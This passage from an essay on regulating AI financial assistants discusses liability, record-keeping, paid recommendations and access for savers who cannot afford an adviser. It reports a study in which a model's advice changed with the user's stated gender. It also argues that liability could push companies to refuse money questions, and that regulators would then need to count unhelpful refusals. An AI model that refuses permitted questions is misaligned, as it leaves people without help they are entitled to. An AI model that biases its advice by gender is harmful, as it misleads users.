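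Choukhmane and colleagues added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests for financial advice, and the model recommended holding different percentages in stocks. The stated gender accounted for about a third of the difference between the advice to men and to women, and the rest came from what they asked. The effect of stated gender may reflect women's longer lives, or it may reflect prejudice. A human adviser who treated two clients differently would have to explain why, but quite possibly nobody at the company behind the model chose this difference or can explain it.

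But Koskinen's standard of full, informed responsibility is higher than a client needs. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without knowing what the employee was thinking. Similarly, a law could make an AI company pay for certain errors even if nobody understands how the model made them. Mills notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue the model, but this doesn't prevent anyone from suing the company.

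Advice is also easier to justify publicly than some scientific results. An adviser can write down why a transfer suits the saver, and a second adviser can check those reasons against her pension documents, regardless of how the first adviser reached them. An AI could draft the reasons for an adviser to sign. The signature would protect the saver only if the adviser had checked the draft, and the experiments with radiologists suggest that people can miss an AI's mistakes even in their own field.

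Liability can therefore replace some of the trust that Koskinen thinks is missing, but someone has to notice the error first. The saver can't tell bad advice from bad luck, so a right to compensation for poor returns would do her little good. She would gain more from a duty to record what the assistant asked, what it recommended and why, and whether anyone paid for the recommendation. An ombudsman could judge that record without waiting to see how the investments perform.

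### People who have no affordable expert

A serious drawback of licensing is that most people would probably go without advice if only authorised advisers could answer questions about savings. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. Choukhmane's results suggest that many of the others would do better following an assistant than carrying on as they are. Choukhmane also notes that the people who would benefit most from advice are often those with the least money.

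Full liability could also shut the same people out. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers to money questions are wrong, and that one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a £1,000 loss that the company has to repay. (These figures are invented.) The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.01 × £1,000, or £0.50 per answer. A company that offers free answers would probably start charging for them or refuse money questions.

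This is a good argument against requiring a licence for every answer about money, but a weak one against any duties at all. Labelling paid recommendations costs a company little unless it was counting on people not to notice that they are paid for. Telling the saver that she is about to give up a guaranteed income, and should see an adviser first, costs almost nothing. Compensation could be limited to errors provable from a record, such as misstating a tax rule, and to companies that present their product as suitable for financial decisions. Even these duties might make some companies too cautious, so a regulator would need to count unhelpful refusals as well as wrong answers.

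A public service could help people whom neither advisers nor companies serve well. Mills proposed a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to help people understand and manage their money. The FCA decided to build on existing work instead, according to The Paypers. Free models passed Saturn's test less often than paid ones, so people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to get a less accurate assistant.
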